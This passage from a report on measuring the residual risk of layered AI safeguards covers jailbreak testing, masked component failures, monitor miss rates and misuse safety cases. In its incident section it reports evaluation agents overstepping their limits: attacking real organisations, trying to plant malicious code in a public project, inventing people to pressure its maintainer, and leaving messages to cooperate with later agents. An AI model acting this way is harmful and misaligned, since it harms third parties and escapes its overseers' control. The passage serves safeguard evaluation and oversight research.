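In the fourth step, the developer plans how to repeat the assessment, since attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. In the last step, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into an argument that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. UK AISI would like outsiders to review this argument and developers to publish it, with redactions if necessary.

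UK AISI accepts attacks on "either all safeguards combined or individual components" as evidence, so a developer could apparently follow the third step with end-to-end results alone. But that would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the process, because a developer who lists a filter and refusal training as separate safeguards, and argues that the protection will last, needs to know whether each one works.

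Singapore AISI wrote its guidance for people who test finished applications, such as customer-service chatbots. It recommends that the test version have the same filters, tools, memory of past conversations and connections to other services as the real one. For an agent, testers should examine the steps it took and compare its actions with its own report of them. Some failures should be unacceptable however well the system performs overall, and testers should retest until the developer has fixed them.

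The same guidance tells evaluators to ask, before they start, "What are the risks that emerge if guardrails fail?" To find out, an evaluator has to switch off a guardrail or at least simulate its failure. This may be difficult for a company that builds its product on another company's model, because it may control only the filters it added.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law does not specify which technical tests provide meaningful evidence. The EU's Code of Practice names four risks that matter most: chemical, biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The duty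 to mitigate is a reason to test in more than one configuration, because a developer can't show that a safeguard reduces a risk without an estimate of the risk when the safeguard is absent.

Emmerson and colleagues built a public index of 18 models that lets readers combine how safely a model behaves with how capable it is. If s is the safety score and c the capability score, both out of 100, the combined score is

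s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

where the reader chooses w, the weight on capability. A model with s = 90 and c = 60 scores 90 if the reader ignores capability, 40 if only capability counts, and 60 if the two count equally. The formula reflects the fact that good behaviour matters more when its failure would be more dangerous. But c measures general ability, so it cannot replace a test of what a helpful-only model knows about, say, biology.

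Averaging also hid poor answers in their index. When they counted only each model's worst answer to the various rewordings of a question, the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

### When the agent acts outside the test

Testing without safeguards can be dangerous. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which agents based on seven models tried to solve two cyber ranges in 122 runs. UK AISI had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

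In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer, who refused the change. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it.

Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs in total, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. The resulting proportions, 21% and 3%, are therefore not failure rates.

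The behaviour began on 25 July. UK AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation in real time, so the agents had been active for up to three days.

Developers build cyber classifiers to stop people from misusing a model, but they might also stop an agent that goes too far on its own. UK AISI had switched the classifiers off, so its results cannot show whether they would have done so here. A tester who removes a layer to measure ability also removes any other protection that layer provided, and needs to replace it. UK AISI is adding finer controls on internet access and live monitoring that can block actions outside the test. It will also check that each task has a legitimate solution.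 In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe there was none, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during another cyber evaluation. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The comparison is fair only if Astra also ran without those safeguards. In a different simulation, UK AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra may therefore have improved on the behaviour OpenAI tested while getting worse on another.

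### Whether outsiders should test only the public product

These dangers are a good argument for limiting outside testers to the product that users get. Another reason is that readers can easily mistake what a model does without safeguards for what any customer could get it to do. Every helpful-only model that leaves the developer is also another copy that someone might steal or misuse. Deep access takes what OpenAI describes as "bespoke" work, and it requires companies to reveal details that would help an attacker or a competitor. Only a few trusted organisations can have such access, and only if the company consents.

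Public testing can involve far more people. Anthropic values its bug bounties, which pay members of the public for finding weaknesses, because they bring in many varied reports. Some faults that insiders find may also hardly matter in practice. OpenAI notes that UK AISI found failures that would be much harder for an attacker without the same access to discover.

But attackers as a group have much more time than any team of testers. A tester with detailed information may find in a few weeks what outsiders would otherwise discover over a year, early enough for the developer to fix it before release. Outside testers restricted to the public product would also have to trust the developer's claims about each layer. With that access alone, SecureBio could not have found the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra or confirmed the repair.

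Some tests are also much more dangerous than others. SecureBio's most important finding came from a model that answered questions with its classifiers off and its own refusals supposedly intact. Such a model is much safer to share than a helpful-only one, and testing refusals does not require an agent with open access to the internet. A developer worried about the risks could therefore let more outsiders test the model in conversation with its classifiers off, and reserve the helpful-only model and unprotected agents for a few testers who can contain them.

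## From test results to an estimate of residual risk

An attack success rate measures how often attacks succeeded in a test, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the released service is likely to cause. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, warn that most evaluations before release give only limited evidence about how often a model will misbehave afterwards. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends replacing pass/fail counts with calibrated probabilities, and calculating risk as severity multiplied by likelihood. Masking can distort the estimate of likelihood, and therefore the estimate of risk.

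### When a layer is off

In the invented test of 1,000 harmful prompts, 0.1% succeeded with the filter on and 40% with it off. Suppose that crashes and faulty updates leave the filter off for 1% of the time, or nearly four days a year. If attempts arrive evenly, the true attack success rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.4 ≈ 0.005

or 0.5%, five times the end-to-end figure. Four in five successful attacks would happen during outages. Even 22 hours of outage a year would be enough to double the rate.

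The same calculation works for any stack. A configuration, c, is one combination of working and broken layers. Then

overall attack success rate = sum over all c of w(c) × s(c)

where w(c) is the share of attempts that meet configuration c and s(c) is the share of those that succeed. For the filter and the model's refusal training, the terms are:

| Configuration | Success rate in the example | Test that measures it |
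|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.1% | End-to-end test |
| Filter off | 40% | Test of the unfiltered model |
| Refusal training broken | At most 1% | Component test of the filter |
| Both off | Up to 100% | Test of the helpful-only model |

An end-to-end test run when everything works supplies only the top row. Since neither kind of attack test provides the weights, w(c), a developer has to estimate them from outage logs, update records and regular checks of each layer, much as a plant operator relies on proof tests.

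Masking affects the estimate through the second row. If an update had cut the model's refusal rate from 95% to 60%, the success rate with the filter off would have risen from 5% to 40%. The overall rate would have more than tripled, from 0.15% to 0.5%, while the end-to-end test result would have stayed at 0.1%.

The weights are shares of attempts, which may differ from shares of time. If attackers notice an outage and tell each other, a tenth of the year's attempts might fall within that 1% of the time, and the overall rate would be about 4%. A configuration could also be a route that a filter never checks, such as uploaded files, or a product with fewer layers than the one the developer tested. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report how adequate their safeguards are for each major deployment configuration,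 which would give outsiders some of the terms in this sum.

### What a score of zero rules out

Many tests end with no successful attacks at all. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that an attack success rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent attempts without a success.

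Trajectory Labs saw no successes in 720 runs against Claude Code, which gives an upper bound of 0.42% on the success rate. But those runs were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios. If all ten repeats of a scenario always end the same way, the test contained only 72 independent results and the bound is 4.2%. The right bound is probably between these two. If r is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, the 720 runs are equivalent to 720 / (1 + 9r) independent ones. With r = 0.5, that is 131 runs, for a bound of 2.3%. A tester who has seen no successes can't estimate r from the results, so it is safest to report both the bound based on runs and the bound based on scenarios.

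Both bounds assume that future attempts are, in effect, drawn from the same pool as the tested ones, so neither covers a new kind of attack. The attack Rehberger later developed for Claude Code came from outside that pool, so its three successes in five runs don't contradict a bound of 4.2%, or even 0.42%. Running the 72 scenarios a thousand times each would not have helped predict that attack.

A test with a few successes has similar limits. The invented test had one success in 1,000 prompts, a rate of 0.1%, and the corresponding bound is about 4.7/n, or 0.47%. More prompts would narrow the gap between the two figures but would not show what happens when the filter is off.

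Two systems can also score zero for very different reasons. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared two stacks of safeguards that protected an agent against prompt injection. One stack had a gate that allowed high-risk actions only if the platform had recorded the user's approval, and a sandbox that restricted the details of each action, such as who could receive money. The other had a warning in the system prompt and a keyword filter. None of the 360 attacks, 12 variants in each of 30 scenarios, succeeded against either stack. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.8% if all 360 attacks count as independent, and about 10% if only 30 do.

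The agent completed all 20 harmless tasks with the gate and sandbox, and none with the warning and keyword filter. On two other sets of tests, the warning and keyword filter let through 1.9% and 6.2% of attacks, though the 6.2% was just one attack out of 16. The gate and sandbox had only one weakness, a gap involving passwords that Yin had listed as outside their scope, and it let through 0.5% of attacks.

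Yin attributes the difference to what each zero depends on. The gate checks a record that an attacker cannot write to, so it blocked dangerous actions even when the agent had fallen for the attack and proposed them. The other stack's zero depends on how the model responds to the warning. Yin expects a strong enough attack to overcome that warning, but the warning withstood seven rounds of adaptive attack when tested alone, so the prediction is unconfirmed.

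The better stack also masked a weakness. The gate stopped every attack by itself, so the fact that none got through the stack provided no evidence about the sandbox. When Yin tested the sandbox alone, it let through 6.7% of attacks, and 30% after an attacker had several chances to adapt. If someone found a way to forge approvals, the sandbox would be the only protection left. Yin ran this small study alone and built all four defences, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial products.

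Statistical guarantees have the same problem with scope. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes how to choose a filter's instructions so that its rate of missed attacks stays below a set level, with a certificate based on a finite sample. This is useful for one layer but doesn't bound the risk from the whole service. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) derives guarantees for a detector but warns that they do not certify an entire deployed system or cover future adaptive attacks. According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a detector's past successes are not enough to support a claim that it will catch unanticipated forms of deception.

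By contrast, one harmful answer from the live service proves that some risk remains, however well each layer scored.

### Testing a later layer on what gets past the earlier ones

When testers can't run enough end-to-end attempts to measure a very low rate, they can calculate it one layer at a time. For two layers,

joint miss rate = (miss rate of layer 1) × (miss rate of layer 2 on the cases that layer 1 missed)

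A third layer adds a third factor, its miss rate on the cases that both earlier layers missed. The formula is exact even if the layers' misses are not independent. In the invented test, it gives the correct rate of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1%. Using the model's 40% miss rate on all prompts instead gave 0.4%, which is four times too high.

More often, using the ordinary rate makes a system look too safe. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured this with 647 harmful requests, each in a blunt, a direct and an indirect version. A blunt version might name the harm, while an indirect one might only imply it. Karne sent each version to the open model Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

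Karne then ran four guard models on the same requests, with thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. They missed:

| Guard model | All 647 blunt requests | All 647 indirect requests | The 340 indirect requests that the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 6% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1% | 60% | 74% |
| WildGuard | 1% | 46% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 41% | 45% |

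The last column has the right numbers to multiply. The model answered 53% of the indirect requests, and Llama Guard 3 missed 96% of the ones the model answered, so about 50% of all indirect requests got past both. Using the guard's miss rate on all indirect requests would have predicted 45%, and using its 6% miss rate from a benchmark of blunt requests would have predicted only 3%.

The guards and the model made the same kind of mistake, because both treated explicit wording as a sign of harm. Karne checked that the milder wording had not made the requests harmless. The model refused 344 requests in their explicit form but answered them in a milder one, and for 86% of these, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful. No attacker was adapting to the guards, so the shared mistakes arose from ordinary differences in wording.

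Testing later layers this way requires many prompts. If a filter misses 1% of harmful prompts, a tester needs about 30,000 to collect 300 for the next layer. This may still be practical, because only those 300 go to the main model, which uses much more compute than the filter. An attacker who searches for prompts that pass the filter can supply more of them, but the result then applies to that attacker's prompts and could differ for someone else's.

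Testing an output filter requires the model's actual answers to prompts that passed the earlier layers. A helpful-only model can produce plenty of harmful answers, but they may be plainer than those from a jailbroken model. If the jailbreak asked for an encoded answer, for example, the filter might recognise the plain version but miss the encoded one.

### From red-team effort to expected harm

Even an accurate joint miss rate doesn't measure how many people will try to cause harm, how long they will persist or how much damage they could do. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to include all of these. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs, which UK AISI helped to write, concerns an imaginary developer whose model, without safeguards, could help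 a novice cause large-scale harm.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt is more than two weeks of work towards the harm. The safeguards include refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans, a bounty for jailbreaks, and daily updates that patch known weaknesses.

To begin the calculation, experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person might make. The developer pays a red team to attack its system by trying to get the guarded assistant to fulfil these requests. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only model gives. The result for each red-team member is a curve showing how many requests that person got the assistant to fulfil in a given amount of time.

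The developer tests bans separately because banning red team members would keep interrupting their work. Instead, the system tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and that time determines the size of the penalty. This is a sensible way to combine the two tests because the red team's actual suspicious requests trigger the penalties. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical.

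An "uplift model" then turns time into risk. With a attempts per year and expected damage D from each success, the annual risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here f(t) describes how attackers differ in the time they are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards reduce the risk by slowing attackers down. If a novice using the unprotected model makes Q requests per day, r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, then

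p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The guarded model gives the attacker the same chance of success, but later. The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all. (The printed formula for the risk with no assistant contains the symbol for the unprotected one, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and half of the attackers give up after 30 days and half after 90. An attacker makes two requests per day of productive work, and each takes an extra day to get past the safeguards. Ninety days with the guarded model are therefore worth only 30 with the unprotected one. With some invented chances of success, the results are:

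| Available assistant | Success after 30 days | Success after 90 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Unprotected | 1% | 4% | 0.50 |
| Guarded | 0% | 1% | 0.10 |

The guarded assistant adds 0.05 successes per year. If each success would cause $100 million of damage, the uplift in expected damage is $5 million per year. The developer compares this figure with the highest risk it will accept. Without safeguards, the uplift would be $45 million per year.

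Clymer and colleagues expect the guarded figure to change, because far more people attack a released product than a test version. In their safety case, the red team therefore keeps working after release, and the developer must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimate approaches the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. The risk took three months to exceed the limit, which leaves a margin of two months, or less if the developer is slow to discover the jailbreak. The one-month deadline and the simulation's parameters are examples and do not describe any real company.

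### Where the safety case could break

In their simulation, Clymer and colleagues handle masking by assuming that if the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves like the unprotected model, so they don't need to know how much protection each remaining layer would provide. The FAA similarly allows aircraft manufacturers to treat a hidden failure as though it had already happened. The assumption is cautious for estimating the size of the danger, but the three months start when the jailbreak appears, and the simulation doesn't show how quickly anyone would find a masked fault.

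The main evaluation tests refusal training and both classifiers together, so it could miss a fault in one of them. The safety case also includes the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence for this is the developer's commitments and the argument that no outsider seems both able and motivated to remove them. That evidence covers deliberate removal, but a classifier can also stop working by accident.

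Such a failure could weaken several safeguards at once. The classifiers block harmful text, log the incidents that lead to bans, and identify many of the jailbreaks that the daily updates patch. If they miss a new jailbreak completely, the attacker gets the answer and keeps the account, and the weakness remains until someone reports it. A developer who counted blocking, bans and patching as three independent protections would underestimate the residual risk.

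Other links in the argument have their own weak points:

| Link | What the safety case assumes | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | The set represents what attackers would ask | The experts overlook an easier route to harm |
| Red team | Its members are more skilled than the average novice | An expert publishes a jailbreak that novices can copy |
| Tested safeguards | They are no stronger than those in the live service | A filter that worked in the test misses some live traffic |
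| Slowdown | Attackers make the same requests in the same order and at a fixed daily pace | An attacker gets what matters from a few crucial requests |
| Effect of the assistant | It changes the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes | It also makes an attempt cheaper or attracts people who would not have tried |
| Number of attempts | Attempts are independent, and their number per year is fixed | A published jailbreak prompts many people to try at once |
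| Response | The developer acts before an attempt can succeed | The harm takes days to carry out |

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but that developers can compensate by choosing conservative values, such as a higher number of attempts than experts expect. They call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too much caution could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. They leave fast-moving threats as an open problem because no patch would arrive in time.

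The argument is harder to apply to the models of late 2026. It assumes that the assistant can increase the risk only by helping novices, and it relies partly on the assistant being unable to cause large-scale harm by itself. A developer could hardly assume the latter in cybersecurity now that two OpenAI models have completed UK AISI's hardest cyber range unaided. The argument also relies on evidence from 2024 that models cannot fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests, and a developer would have to show this again for each new model.

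Despite these weaknesses, the method makes disagreements easier to settle. Someone who doubts the $5 million figure in the example can question a particular input, such as the extra day per request, and ask for a better test of it. An attack success rate of 0.1% isn't linked to harm in this way.

### What companies have committed to show

A calculation like this needs a limit to compare the result with, and companies have seldom stated one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI companies' published policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria from established risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

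Under the criteria, a company should give roughly the chain of reasoning that Clymer and colleagues set out. It should first say how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It should then choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a capability test, and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet when the model reaches that score. Finally, it should explain why meeting the standard keeps the remaining risk below the limit.

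The companies' median score was 17% for analysing and evaluating risk and 21% for treating it, which includes safeguards. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Without a measurable limit, a company cannot prove that its safeguards are sufficient, even if every layer performs well.

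Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies actually do, so low scores do not mean that the safeguards themselves are weak. The scoring also involved some judgement. They point out that AI risk management is young compared with risk management in aviation or nuclear power. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the gap came from missing commitments that at least one company had already made.

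### Multiplying layers that share failures

If a company has no joint measurement and multiplies its layers' miss rates instead, it is assuming that the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this assumption matters. When ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and a disaster requires all ten to fail, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques always fail together.

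The result is closer to the second figure even when only half of each technique's failures are shared. Suppose that a condition with a 5% chance defeats every technique, and that each otherwise fails independently often enough to bring its own failure rate to 10%. The chance that all of them fail is:

| Number of techniques | If failures are independent | If half the failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
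| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

Dung and Mai looked for such shared conditions among seven techniques for alignment, which aims to make a model itself behave safely. They considered seven general "failure modes", each a condition that gives a technique a real chance of failing:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety.
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
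- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

They summarise how many of these affect each technique as follows:

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes | Unclear |
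|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | A model rates them using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers change concepts inside the model | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
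| Iterated amplification | People split tasks into parts that weaker models can do | 2 | 0 |

The three training methods at the top share five failure modes, so combining them may add little. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair, because the only failure mode they clearly share is dangerous generalisation, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. The summary isn't entirely reliable, however. According to the accompanying discussion, deception and collusion may also be problems for iterated amplification, which would raise its total from two failure modes to four.

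These counts can't replace the correlations in a risk calculation. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception but fail against different deceptive models, and one failure mode may be far more likely than another. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it covers ways to train models rather than filters around a service. It therefore gives a reason to check a safeguard stack for shared failures, but it doesn't estimate how common they are.

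Correlated layers are still useful. In the example with half the failures shared, the second technique cuts the risk from 10% to 5.3%, which could prevent a lot of harm. Yang measured a similar benefit with two judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions but together missed 5.2%.

It is a mistake to claim the full benefit of independence for layers that share failures. Shared failures also affect which layer a developer should add. In the same example, adding a second technique that failed 20% of the time, but independently of the first, would reduce the risk to 2%. A technique that failed half as often but shared its failures with the first would leave the risk at 5.3%. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail in the usual ways. They also see value in keeping some methods in reserve, in case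 conditions change and the current ones stop working.

An extra layer usually adds false alarms too, so a fair comparison has to account for them. Karne tested every pair of seven monitors: the four guard models and three detectors that read the main model's internal activity. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if they were independent. On the 344 requests that the model answered only in softer wording, the best single monitor missed 153 and the best pair missed 108.

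Nearly all of that improvement came from being stricter. The pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, and when Karne made the single monitor strict enough to flag 1.8% as well, it missed 116. With false alarms held at 1%, the best monitor alone did at least as well as any pair that flagged a request when either monitor did, and all seven together missed 184. A developer considering another correlated filter should first check what the best existing one would catch with a stricter threshold.
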